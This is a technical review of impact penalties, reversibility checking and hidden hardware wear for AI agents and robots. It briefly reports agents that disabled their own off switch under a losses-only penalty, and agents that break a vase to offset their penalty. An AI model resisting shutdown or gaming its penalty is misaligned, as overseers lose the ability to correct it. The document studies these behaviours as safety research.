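| Sushi | Taking a dish off a conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it | Relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline |
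| Vase | Rescuing a vase from a belt for a reward, then putting it back to break | Most measures with the inaction baseline |
| Box | Pushing a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it | Unreachability with every baseline |

The sushi agent interferes because a customer's meal is an irreversible change from the starting state, whoever caused it. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in that world, so the penalty made things worse. The unreachability penalty avoided the problem only because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did. The penalty therefore stayed at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices.

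Putting the vase back is an example of *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes the effects of its earlier actions to reduce its penalty. Without the agent, the vase would have fallen off the belt and broken, so the inaction baseline penalizes the agent for as long as the vase is intact, which gives it a reason to break the vase. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive by penalizing each action only once. In the box world, the agent has to move the box to reach its goal, and whichever way it pushes the box, it can't restore the exact earlier arrangement. Unreachability therefore gives the maximum penalty to both a harmless push and a permanent one, whereas relative reachability counts how many arrangements each push rules out.

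Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline did well in all three worlds, but under favourable conditions. The agent received the full state, a perfect model supplied the results of inaction, and the researchers chose β for each world to produce the behaviour they wanted.

Offsetting may sometimes be desirable. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and must close it to stop the wind from knocking over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, and a forecast of later effects that assumes the agent does nothing more, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. They conclude that existing baselines either remove all offsetting or allow the bad kind along with the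 good. They also point out that inaction can be a terrible baseline, because an agent that does nothing while driving on a motorway will crash.

The stepwise baseline gives an agent no incentive to repair damage it has caused. The inaction baseline does provide that incentive, but only to the extent that the deviation measure detects the damage.

### The cart under relative reachability

In the inaction baseline, the cart stays parked at (A,0), and γ = 1. A cart that starts there can be in four states, and each crossing makes one more of them unreachable. The penalty over states is the number of unreachable states divided by four, and the penalty over rooms is the number of unreachable rooms divided by two.

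| Present state | States still reachable | Penalty over states | Rooms still reachable | Penalty over rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,0) | 4 | 0 | A, B | 0 |
| (B,1) | 3 | 0.25 | A, B | 0 |
| (A,2) | 2 | 0.5 | A, B | 0 |
| (B,3) | 1 | 0.75 | B | 0.5 |

The penalty rises by 0.25 with each crossing when computed over states, but when computed over rooms it doesn't rise for the first two crossings and rises by 0.5 at the third. The stepwise baseline gives the same increases. All three crossings did equal damage, but anyone who relies on the rooms will attribute all of it to the third, even if a different driver made each crossing.

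The rooms column also assumes that whoever computes it knows how the wheels wear and only leaves wear out of the list of things to preserve. An agent that has to learn reachability from readings would do worse. Krakovna and colleagues' program starts by treating every state as unreachable from every other and adds routes as the agent makes transitions, assuming that the environment is deterministic. If it ran on room readings, it would record a route from A to B and one from B to A during the first round trip. The update would not delete the second route when the cart stops, so the penalty would stay at 0 even at (B,3).

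With discounting, the room-based penalty can encourage wear. Let γ be 0.99, the value in the experiments. A cart at (B,1) is one step from A, whereas the baseline cart is already there, so the agent incurs a penalty of 0.005 for every step it spends in B. This gives it an incentive to drive back to A, which restores the reading and brings the room-based penalty to zero, but adds wear and raises the penalty over states from 0.25 to about 0.50.

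Adding every hidden variable to the state is a poor remedy. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment almost any action changes later details, even the weather, so a very fine description makes all actions look harmful and the agent does nothing. Someone has to choose which variables to count, such as wheel wear, and which to ignore, such as the exact position of the dust.

### Attainable utility and hidden wear

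In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner (2018) rejects the idea that impact is about differences between states. He thinks relative reachability needs a sensible representation of the world and a perfect measure of distance, and that there may be no simple way to get either. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019) makes the same objection. He argues that the power to achieve goals is what matters, and that those goals can be utility functions over histories of actions and observations. An agent can then measure its impact without listing the states of the world.

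For each step of a plan, the agent compares taking the step and then waiting for the rest of the plan with waiting from that step on. The penalty grows with the difference in how well it could pursue each goal, whether that difference is a gain or a loss, because gaining a lot of power is also an impact. Turner scales the penalties by the impact of some tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip. Each action adds its own non-negative penalty, so the agent can't lower the total by offsetting an earlier action's effects.

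Whether this penalty captures the cart's wear depends on the goals. If the two goals are to end up reading A and to end up reading B, the penalties after one, two and three crossings are 0, 0 and 0.5, just as for relative reachability over rooms. Suppose instead that there are three goals about histories: to see the room change at least once from now on, at least twice, and at least three times. A cart at (A,0) can achieve all three, at (B,1) two, at (A,2) one and at (B,3) none. Compared with the parked cart, the penalties are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so each crossing adds 1/3. Turner's point holds here, because the penalty tracks wear exactly even though the goals are defined only in terms of rooms.

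It does so only if the goals cover enough future steps. Goals that cover only the next k steps cannot separate k-step equivalent states, so one-step goals cannot distinguish (A,0) from (A,2). If the wheels lasted 10,000 crossings, the first round trip would lower the value of a goal that rewards every crossing by only 2 parts in 10,000.

The agent also needs a model that predicts the wear. Turner's model takes the full history as input, so it could in principle count crossings. But an agent that has only driven new carts will expect to keep crossing indefinitely, whether it starts from (A,0) or (A,2), so it will compute a penalty of zero.

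Finally, the loss has to reduce what the agent itself can do. Turner considered measuring people's ability to achieve their goals but chose the agent's ability as a proxy because it is simpler and, he thinks, leads to better behaviour. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), on training networks to care for others, objects that such methods protect the agent's own options. If the agent hands the cart over at the end of its shift and its goals all concern what it will observe afterwards, wear doesn't affect its ability to achieve them, even though the next driver will get stuck in B.

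Attainable utility doesn't require a list of states, but it does require a list of goals, and it detects a hidden difference only if one of those goals depends on that difference. Krakovna and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, attainable utility with one reward function for each state becomes a form of relative reachability.

A penalty that counts gains as well as losses also penalizes the agent for repairs. If the agent has the wheels replaced at (A,2), two of the three goals become attainable again and the stepwise penalty is 2/3. If the penalty counted only losses, it would be zero. But Krakovna and colleagues found a reason to count both. In a world where the agent could disable its own off switch, agents using the inaction baseline disabled it when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when the penalty counted any difference.

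### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly cites these measures as precursors, though some papers still use parts of the older methods. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites both relative reachability and the precedence estimator, and notes that for language-model agents, researchers have mostly considered side effects when evaluating the agent. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline and penalizes only negative effects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces inaction with a reference action, which the designer can fix in advance or take from an existing policy, and subtracts a penalty proportional to the harm rate relative to that action. For a car on a motorway, the reference action could be staying in lane.

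*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the attainable utility penalty but replaces the goals with scores from a group of overseers, which may be smaller models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for the proposed action and for a cautious default. Its weight λ changes after every action by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the observed loss, α is the rate of bad outcomes the user will tolerate and η is a step size. The paper's guarantee concerns observed losses. Damage that nobody observes counts as ℓ = 0 and lowers λ, so two crossings without a visible problem would slightly weaken the penalty on the cart's agent just before the third.

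Other researchers ask people to declare reversibility instead of estimating it from experience. In *POLAR*, by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), a person records whether the effect of each tool that changes something can be reversed by another tool, can be compensated for at a loss (such as a cancellation fee), or cannot be undone. Before each call, the program looks for a sequence of undo steps and scores it between 0 and 1 by its weakest step. It blocks the call if the score is below 0.80.

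A declaration can cover effects that no reading shows. If the author marks a tool as having an outside side effect, its score is 0 whatever the database contains. Someone who knows about wheels could mark "cross" as using them up, so that the cart got a warning before its first crossing instead of its third. But then every crossing would score 0 and the cart would never move. Unreachability had the same fault in the box world, where it penalized a small permanent loss as much as a large one. If the author doesn't know about wheel wear, POLAR cannot detect it, because it checks its declarations against a database and a record of past tool calls and does not simulate the complete state after the action.

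Kang and colleagues tested six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. With the veto, average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, and the two with the highest initial scores scored lower. Kang and colleagues note that task reward does not measure prevented harm, so these figures mostly show how much the veto reduces task reward and where it happens to raise it.

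*Revisable by Design* also sorts actions into classes. It describes the safest class as actions that leave the outside world unchanged, but its formal condition requires only that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file meets that condition even though it changes the outside world, so a program that tested only the formal condition would wrongly put deletion in the safest class.

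Waghmare and Sufi have built the largest collection of such declarations described here, with ratings for 536 tools on 20 servers. Their scale has five classes, from R0 to R4. R1 requires exact restoration, R2 allows a limited difference that the person in charge accepts, and R4 includes any disclosure to outsiders. The program also assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise, so missing information leads to a cautious rating, whereas an estimator gives a good score when its data include no wheel failures.

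They count restoration as exact only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or user can already write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A later reading that matches the earlier one does not show that any of these conditions was met.

The ratings are still rough. One of the two researchers, working with AI suggestions, reviewed 150 tools and settled on a rating for 148. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft registry, 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count what outsiders might have observed, and some was about who could carry out the recovery.

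## Undoing an action when the earlier state is unknown

Suppose an agent sets a switch to 1 without looking at it first. If the switch was at 0, undoing the action means setting it back to 0, and if it was already at 1, undoing it means doing nothing. No single plan works in both cases, and the action has destroyed the information needed to choose between them.

In the cart example, the present state was unknown, but a wear counter would reveal it. The agent at the switch can see the present state but doesn't know the earlier one. Both histories lead to the same present state, so no later test of the switch can tell them apart, however good the sensors are. The degree of reversibility doesn't reflect this difficulty. It is 1 for both earlier states because it is defined using the best policy for each one separately, as if the agent knew which one it had started from.

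An agent can undo setting a switch to 1 if it first reads the switch and notes the old value. One bit is enough for a switch, and three bits are enough for a dial with eight positions. The note only has to distinguish earlier states that lead to the same result, so an agent that overwrites one field in a large database only needs to save that field's old value. A "flip" command needs no note, because 0 and 1 lead to different results and a second flip reverses either. The note is itself a small residue, but an agent that deletes it before undoing the action has to guess the old value.

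### Reverse plans

Eiter, Erdem and Faber, in *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, consider an agent whose plan has gone wrong, such as a shopper who put overly expensive milk in the cart several steps ago. The agent can recover by returning to the point of failure and continuing from there. To return, it may use a *reverse plan*, a fixed sequence of actions that always leads from the result of an action to the state before it. The sequence has to work for every state the agent might have started from and every outcome the action might have had. The state to return to is "in general unknown" (Eiter, Erdem and Faber, 2008, *Undoing the effects of action sequences*), unlike the goal in ordinary planning.

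Their main example is a robot that moves blocks. If it throws block a from block c towards block d, a may land anywhere. Carrying a block always works, so "carry a to c" reverses the throw wherever a landed. This reverse plan exists because the throw command specifies where the block came from. Like "set to 1", the command "carry a to c" has no reverse plan because it leaves out the earlier state. A sequence can have a reverse plan even if some of its steps do not. If the robot throws a from c and then carries it to the table, "carry a to c" undoes both steps.

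The agent observes nothing while it carries out a reverse plan, so one sequence of actions must succeed from every possible starting state. This is called *conformant planning*. Eiter and colleagues also define conditional reverse plans, which apply only if the present state meets some condition. These help with a robot that can pick up a block only if it knows where the block is now, but not with the switch, which is at 1 in either case.

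One way to find reverse plans is to give the planner a second copy of every variable. The copies keep their starting values, and the planner looks for a sequence of actions after which the real variables match the copies again, whatever the starting state was. If such a sequence is split at any point, the second part is a reverse plan for the first. No such sequence can begin with "set to 1", because from then on the switch has the same value whether it started at 0 or 1, while its copy still holds the starting value. An agent can search in advance and store the results in a library. When something goes wrong, it can assemble a reverse plan from the library in polynomial time, if the library contains the necessary pieces.

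### Undoability and contingent planning

A more lenient definition lets the way of undoing an action depend on the earlier state. In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, Daum, Torralba and colleagues call an action *undoable* if, for every reachable state in which the agent can take it, some sequence of actions then leads back to that state. They test this by translating the question into *contingent planning*, in which a plan can include observations and branch on the results.

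The translation treats two kinds of variable differently:

- *Environment variables* are those the action doesn't touch. They still have their earlier values when the undo starts, so the undo plan may observe them. Extra markers record what each value was and whether the present value matches it.
- *Overwritten variables* are those the action sets without its precondition (the condition for taking it) saying what they were before. The translation creates a separate planning problem for each combination of earlier values.

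For "set to 1", this gives two problems, one with the goal of returning to 0 and one with the goal of returning to 1. Both have solutions, so the action counts as undoable. That is correct for an agent that recorded the earlier value, but an agent that didn't observe it can't use either solution, because it doesn't know which problem it has to solve.

Some undo plans have to observe environment variables. In one benchmark, a satellite switches off an instrument. Switching it on again wipes its calibration, so the satellite has to turn to a calibration target and then back to where it was pointing. Switching the instrument off didn't change that direction, so the undo plan can observe it before the satellite turns. The planner took 261 seconds to find this plan, which has 20 ordinary actions and 6 observations, but found most other undo plans in under a second.

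Daum and colleagues also define a weaker aim, *rectifiability*, which means reaching a state at least as good as the earlier one, where everything that was true before is true again but other facts may be true as well. In one benchmark, rewinding a film marks it as rewound and disturbs a counter. A reset corrects the counter, but no action can remove the mark, so rewinding is rectifiable but not undoable. The criterion rests on the assumption that no goal or action ever requires a fact to be false. Under that assumption, the switch needs no undo, because leaving it on is at least as good as either earlier state. The assumption fails if some task requires the switch to be off.

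When an action can't be undone in every state, one can look for the largest set of states in which it can. Daum and colleagues add a high-cost "give up" action to the planning problem and average the costs of the branches after each observation. If the action's cost is high enough, the lowest-cost plan includes it only where undoing is impossible, but a cost that high made the search infeasible in practice. With a low cost, they found partial undo plans in five domains, and in four of these the plans worked in half the cases.

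Their main experiment tested rectifiability in 35 domains from planning competitions. In 9 domains, an existing test for one-step undos already covered every action. The new method found undo plans in 4 of the others and proved many actions non-rectifiable in 17. An action can fail the test and still be undoable in practice, because the test can include states that never occur. In one domain, many actions failed even though every action can be undone from the reachable states.

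They also applied the method to a model of 35 operations in Amazon's cloud service. Administrators there face the overwrite problem in practice, since restarting a server can overwrite properties that they cannot restore. An earlier tool by Weber and colleagues checked the model in 3 seconds, but it assumed that all untouched variables were false, so it could in principle pass an action that wasn't undoable. It also wrongly rejected some undoable actions unless someone added preconditions to the model. The contingent planner took about 15 seconds and classified every operation correctly without the added preconditions. Creating a group of automatically scaled servers was rectifiable but not undoable.

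### One undo for every earlier state

*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *uniform reversibility* for cases where a single reverse plan works for every state in a given set. If the set contains all states in which the action is possible, the reversibility is also *universal*. The set can instead contain only the states reachable from a particular start, as *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) explains. If the switch is at 0 in every reachable state, "set to 1" is uniformly reversible over those states but not universally reversible. The agent undoing the action observes nothing in either case, but it knows that the earlier state belonged to the set.

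In *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, Chrpa, Faber and Morak give a simple test for actions that change only variables named in their preconditions. Such an action has a universal reverse plan exactly when some reverse plan uses only the variables in the action's precondition. Suppose a truck drives from A to B on a one-way road, and other roads lead from B to C and from C to A. Driving on through C to A undoes the trip, wherever the packages are. But if each place has room for only one truck, the detour works only when C is free, which the original drive's precondition doesn't require. Chrpa and colleagues therefore define a narrower version of the drive that also requires C to be free, and this version has a universal reverse plan.

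The same approach works for the switch. One can split "set to 1" into two actions, "turn from 0 to 1" and "leave at 1". Each has the earlier value in its precondition and its own fixed undo. The agent has to read the switch to know which action it is taking.

### Actions with several possible outcomes

In *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, Med, Chrpa and colleagues extend these ideas to actions with uncertain results. The agent that undoes the action sees the complete present state at every step and follows a policy. An action is *weakly reversible* if, after each of its outcomes, the agent has some chance of returning to the state before the action. It is *strongly reversible* if the agent is certain to return eventually. This certainty depends on the fairness assumption that an agent that keeps repeating an action will at some point see each of its possible outcomes.

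In one example, someone airs a room by opening a window and a door. Closing the window may break it, so airing is only weakly reversible. If the window can't break while the door is shut, closing the door first gives a strong undo, provided the door was shut to begin with.

The door may already have been open before the airing. Airing requires a closed window but has no precondition on the door, so it overwrites the door's position. Med and colleagues prove that when an action can change a variable its precondition doesn't mention, no single policy strongly reverses it from all states. A weak policy may still exist. With both door and window open, it can list "close the door" and "close the window" as alternatives, and some run will end in the right state, but the agent can't tell which alternative to take. The switch doesn't even have a weak policy of this kind. The policy would have to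 stop at 1 if the switch had been at 1 and keep going if it had been at 0, but it can use only the current position, which is 1 in both cases.

Overwriting is common in planning benchmarks. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* examines 1,871 actions from 20 domains, and 693 of them (37%) can change a variable that their preconditions don't mention. No single policy strongly reverses any of these 693 actions from every state, even with no limit on total action cost. An agent that had recorded the old values might be able to undo many of these actions.

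The paper also shows that an undo can be guaranteed to succeed eventually and still have no limit on its cost. In its example, a shopping agent places an order and then has to undo it, so that the item is back in the cart. If the item has shipped, returning it costs 10, searching for it again costs 1 and adding it to the cart costs 1, so the undo costs at least 12. But adding the item can fail because it has sold out, and then the agent has to search again. Under the fairness assumption the agent will eventually succeed, but the total cost has no upper limit. The search found a strong undo for 889 benchmark actions, and for 506 of them the undo it found had no cost limit. All but two of those 506 come from a single air-travel domain, so the proportion is weak evidence about planning problems in general.

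### How hard it is to decide

Deciding whether an action is reversible is at least as hard as planning. We can turn any planning problem into a question about reversibility by adding two actions. "Start" leads from a new state to the problem's initial state, and "end" leads from any goal state back to the new state. Then "start" is reversible exactly when the original problem has a solution.

The table gives the complexity of each notion and whether "set to 1" meets it over both earlier states. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the description. EXPTIME allows exponential time, and NEXPTIME also allows the computer to guess a solution and check it. Σᵖ₃ lies within PSPACE.

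| Notion | What the undo may depend on | "Set to 1" | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse plan of polynomial length | Nothing | No | Σᵖ₃-complete |
| Undoability, without random outcomes | Earlier state | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Universal uniform reversibility, without random outcomes | Nothing | No | PSPACE-complete |
| Weak reversibility | Earlier and present state | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
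| Weak uniform reversibility | Present state | No | PSPACE-complete |
| Strong reversibility | Earlier and present state | Yes | EXPTIME-complete |
| Strong uniform reversibility | Present state | No | EXPTIME-hard, in NEXPTIME |

The results for weak and strong reversibility come from Med, Morak and colleagues (2025), in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, but they could not settle the exact complexity of the last case, where a single policy must guarantee a return to every earlier state. Two undos that start in different states may pass through the same state. If the policy depends only on the present state, it then cannot determine which earlier state to return to, so an undo can erase the information needed to complete it.

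Chrpa and colleagues point out that contingent planning is EXPSPACE-hard in general. Daum and colleagues use it to answer an easier, PSPACE question. Their benchmark results show that the method is still often fast, since most actions affect only a few variables.

All these results concern particular actions, such as loading package 7 onto truck 2. In *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues study whether templates such as "load a package onto a truck" are reversible for any package and truck. No algorithm can decide this in general if arbitrary logical formulas may describe the relevant states. With a fixed set of objects, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, but its complexity drops back to PSPACE for universal uniform reversibility.

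### The probability of getting back

Even when an agent can't be sure of returning to an unknown earlier state, one can study its chances by modeling the problem as a POMDP. The model includes a hidden copy of the earlier state that never changes, much as in the search for reverse plans. The agent succeeds if the present state matches the copy.

The agent must also declare when the undo is complete, and it succeeds only if the switch is in its earlier state at that moment. Otherwise, it could leave the switch at 1 for a moment, then set it to 0, and be certain of having matched the earlier state at some point. If the earlier state was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the agent's best chance of success is 1/2. If it was 0 with probability 0.9, setting the switch to 0 succeeds with probability 0.9. With a note of the old value, the agent can succeed with probability 1.

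For larger systems, the highest probability of reaching a target can be impossible to compute. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) notes that an algorithm can find this probability in polynomial time when the agent always sees the state. It also cites a 2003 proof by Madani and colleagues that, for POMDPs, no algorithm can approximate the probability in every case, even with an error of up to 1/3. No algorithm can even reliably separate the POMDPs where the probability is above 2/3 from those where it is below 1/3.

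Some related questions remain decidable. An algorithm can determine whether some policy reaches the target with probability exactly 1. It can also compute the best probability of getting back within a fixed number of steps, since there are finitely many plans to compare. For every POMDP, an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of avoiding a set of bad states forever, but no algorithm can do the same for the highest probability of reaching a good state.

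Fijalkow and colleagues prove that the probability can be approximated to any desired precision for a class they call *posterior-deterministic* POMDPs. In these, the current state, the action and the next observation determine the next state, so once an agent knows the state, it will always know it. Their algorithm explores the beliefs the agent could reach and tightens upper and lower bounds on the probability until they are close enough.

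Restoring an unknown earlier state belongs to this class if the agent can see the present state, because the hidden copy of the earlier state never changes. This holds even if the agent can collect unreliable evidence about the past. Suppose the agent at the switch, with 0 and 1 equally likely, can ask witnesses who each independently remember the old position correctly with probability 0.8. Following one witness succeeds 80% of the time, and following the majority of several does better, as with repeated noisy readings. With unlimited witnesses, the agent can bring the probability of success as close to 1 as it likes, but no policy makes it exactly 1. The answer to the decidable question of whether some policy succeeds with probability 1 is therefore "no" here, while the approximation algorithm would return a number close to 1.

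The cart also belongs to the class, because each crossing adds exactly 1 to the wear. The variant whose crossings add 1 or 2 at random does not, because an agent that knew the state would no longer know it after one crossing. The variant's probabilities are still easy to compute, because the cart stops after at most three crossings. The impossibility result concerns systems with no limit on how long the agent can keep trying.

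## Physical wear and used-up resources

An agent can return a switch to its old position if it has a note of that position, but it can't restore worn metal this way. Engineers track wear by calculation because the first visible sign may be a broken part.

### Metal fatigue and Miner's rule

Metal under a changing load can break after many repetitions, even if no single load is strong enough to break it. This is called *fatigue*. Tests on sample parts show how many cycles, N, a part survives at each load. Miner's rule combines different loads by treating each cycle as using up 1/N of the part's life, as Fatemi, in *Variable Amplitude Loading*, explains. After n₁ cycles at one load and n₂ at another, the total damage is

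D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂,

and the rule predicts failure when D reaches 1.

Suppose a bracket in a robot arm would last 100,000 cycles under a light load or 10,000 under a heavy one. After 20,000 light cycles and 5,000 heavy ones, it has used 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 of its life. The bracket may not have a mark on it, and the arm reaches the same pose as when it was new, but the bracket can take only 30,000 more light cycles or 3,000 more heavy ones. You could not work this out from a total count of 25,000 movements, because the heavy cycles were only a fifth of the total but did most of the damage.

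SolidWorks' *Theory of Cumulative Damage*, a help page for engineering software, notes that the rule does not account for the order of the loads. In real metal the order matters, partly because a heavy load can leave stresses in the part that change how much damage later cycles do. Parts can therefore fail well before D reaches 1. Engineers have proposed many nonlinear replacements, but none has become standard.

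A made-up nonlinear rule shows how much the order of the loads could matter. Suppose that using up a fraction x of the bracket's life causes damage of x⁴ under the light load and x² under the heavy load.

- If the heavy cycles come first, they do 0.5² = 0.25 of damage, as much as light cycles would do in 0.71 of the bracket's life. The light cycles raise that fraction to 0.91, which leaves about 9,300 light cycles.
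- If the light cycles come first, they do only 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 of damage, equal to 0.04 of a life under the heavy load. The heavy cycles raise that to 0.54, for damage of 0.29. This equals 0.73 of a life under the light load and leaves about 26,500 light cycles.

Miner's rule gives 30,000 in both cases. If real metal behaves at all like this, a log of the totals is not enough to work out the remaining life.

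### Charge and health in batteries

A battery's *state of charge* is its current charge as a share of its current capacity. Its *state of health* is its current capacity as a share of its capacity when new. *Managing Charging Induced Grid Stress and Battery Degradation in Electric Taxi Fleets* (2025) tracks the two as separate variables for every vehicle.

When a new 50 ampere-hour battery is full, the gauge reads 100%. If its capacity later falls to 45 ampere-hours, the gauge still reads 100% after a full charge, because it shows charge as a percentage of current capacity. The battery's health is now 90%, and recharging doesn't restore the lost capacity, so a robot that could patrol 10 km on a full charge now stops after 9.

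Wheeler, Bultel and colleagues (2025), in *An ageing study of twenty 18650 lithium-ion Graphite/LFP cells*, measured this loss over 24 months. They charged and discharged the cells at 50 °C to speed up ageing, and measured capacity every 100 cycles. Some cells ended with only 30 to 50% of their original capacity. The loss accelerated in two of the seven test conditions, one with fast charging and discharging and one with complete discharges, so extrapolating from the early cycles would have overestimated how long those cells would last. Capacity also falls at room temperature. *Charging Phase Health Indicators for Battery State-of-Health Estimation* (2026) describes a cell from a NASA data set whose health fell from 99.5% to 69.2% over 168 discharges.

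Counting cycles is a poor substitute for measuring a battery's capacity. *Joint Remaining Useful Life Prediction and Capacity Estimation of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) uses a data set in which 124 cells of the same model lasted from about 150 to 2,300 cycles under different fast-charging schedules before falling to 80% of their original capacity. Mileage is also a poor substitute. *Quantifying the Gap Between Laboratory Battery Test Patterns and Field Duty Profiles* (2026) shows that battery health in cars tends to fall with distance driven but varies a great deal at any given mileage.

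Many electric cars also report a figure for battery health, but it may not reflect the battery's measured capacity. In *Battery health reporting fails independent validation across manufacturers*, a study of 1,114 vehicles, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared reported health with the charge a battery takes in during slow charging while its voltage rises through a fixed range. Among 52 light commercial vehicles, this independent measure differed by 24.7% between the most and least used quarters of the group, yet average reported health was 99.6% in one quarter and 100.0% in the other. In another group of cars, the correlation between reported health and measured capacity was only 0.10. The highest correlation was 0.62, among 19 cars of one type, but it turned slightly negative in a wider sample of 63.

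These groups are small, and the measure covers only part of a full charge. However, it tracked full capacity well in laboratory tests on one of the fleet's cell types, with rank correlations above 0.80 for all 60 voltage ranges. The commercial vehicles' health gauge is therefore little better than their charge gauge at showing lost capacity.

### Hysteresis

In a system with *hysteresis*, the current state depends on how the system reached it, so reversing the input does not retrace the same path. *KlaskTron* (2026) describes a game-playing robot that moves a carriage under a board to pull a peg on top magnetically. The peg lags by about 0.4 cm when the carriage changes direction.

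Suppose the peg always trailed the carriage by 0.4 cm, even at rest. If the carriage moves right and stops at the 10 cm mark, the peg stops at 9.6 cm. If the carriage goes on to 20 cm and comes back to 10 cm, the peg stops at 10.4 cm, which is 0.8 cm further right than before. The peg's position depends on the direction from which the carriage last approached, and the carriage's position alone doesn't show that direction.

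Unlike wear, this difference is easy to remove. The agent can move the carriage back to 5 cm and approach 10 from the left again, which puts the peg at 9.6. Machinists deal with loose gears by always approaching a position from the same side.

Metal bent past its elastic limit, such as a bent paper clip, shows hysteresis because it keeps its new shape after the load is removed. Each cycle of bending and straightening adds fatigue damage.

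### Wear in robots that learn by trial and error

*Reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, wears down hardware because it takes many repeated actions, some of them random. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that learns to walk in about an hour. To avoid carrying the robot back to the start, the researchers reversed the rewarded direction whenever it left a circle 30 cm in radius, so that it walked back and forth.

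The robot could keep returning to the same place, but it gradually wore holes in its feet as it learned. Its steps also ground fine dust from the fibreboard floor, which changed the friction. The robot's 24 standard inputs cover its joint angles and speeds, the motion of its body and the direction of the goal, but none directly measures the condition of the feet or the floor. Lupu and colleagues protected the feet with flexible printed "socks".

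The standard inputs also omit heat, though it goes away with rest. In a stress test, a knee motor in the cheaper version of the robot reached its 72 °C limit and shut down after about 30 minutes.

Javed, Modayil and colleagues built a robot that plays video games by moving a real joystick (*Physical Atari*, 2026). The plastic gears in its motors wore out first. After they fixed that, the joystick wore out too, which surprised them because people use the same joystick for long periods without trouble. They blamed the robot's jerky movements. With metal gears, smoother control and a program that briefly releases a motor when its current gets too high, the robots learned for about 145 hours without human help. The metal gears showed no signs of wear after several weeks of continuous use. Two movements with the same start and end can evidently cause very different amounts of wear.

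Javed and colleagues also moved trained policies to a second robot and joystick of the same design, where they did worse in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. The two robots differed because of manufacturing rather than age, but a robot slightly changed by wear may have the same trouble with its own old policy. In the two games where the agent kept learning on the second robot, its performance improved.

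*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against letting such learning conceal changes in the hardware. If a gripper's pads wear smooth and the policy learns to squeeze harder, the success rate may recover while the pads keep wearing. The survey recommends recording the hardware configuration and the measured response with each intended action. These records would show the change in grip.

Wear can also affect the sensors. Suppose an arm receives a command to move a joint to 30° but moves it to 32°. If the encoder, the sensor that measures the joint's angle, is accurate, it reads 32° and the error is visible. If the cause is that the encoder's zero point has slipped by 2°, it reads 30°, so its reading doesn't show the error, though a camera could. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) models both faults and notes that wear often causes the second.

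A record with no failures is weak evidence against this kind of wear. *KlaskTron* reports no hardware failures in more than 30 consecutive games, but it counts only events such as a camera dropout or a lost motor connection as failures.

### Planning around wear

If a robot has an estimate of each joint's health, it can choose movements that spare the weak ones. Li, Zeng and Li (2026), in *RUL-Aware RRT*, adapt a standard method for planning the path of a robot arm. The usual version looks for the shortest path. Theirs minimises, with the settings used in the experiments,

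Σⱼ |Δqⱼ| · (1 + γⱼ/RULⱼ),

where Δqⱼ is how far joint j turns, RULⱼ is its remaining useful life and γⱼ is a weight that is larger for weaker joints. If one joint has 100 units of life left and the other five have 1,000 each, turning the weak joint costs about 5% more than turning another. If it falls to 10 units while the others stay at 1,000, it costs about 60% more.

In simulations that began with one joint at 100 units and five at 1,000, the arm completed 48 to 57% more tasks before the first joint failed than it did under the usual method. With wear proportional to use, the average rose from 33.0 tasks to 51.7. When all six joints started equally healthy, the weakest one had only 0.5 to 4% more life left after 80 tasks than with that method.

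The simulation calculated wear from the angle each joint had turned and gave the planner the exact result, but a real robot would have only an estimate. How much extra wear the healthy joints suffered is also unclear, because Li and colleagues report increases in both the total life used and the total life remaining, which cannot both be right when the starting total is the same.

*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) compares two kinds of controller, both trained on simulated robots with randomly weakened joints. The controllers that also received information about each joint's health consistently did better, so training with weakened joints evidently did not make up for lacking that information.

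### Estimating hidden health

The two main sources of information about a part's hidden health are a record of its past use and a current measurement. Li and colleagues describe ways to update a health estimate using either source or a weighted average of both. A *filter* combines the two step by step, predicting how much the latest use has worn the part and then correcting that prediction with a measurement.

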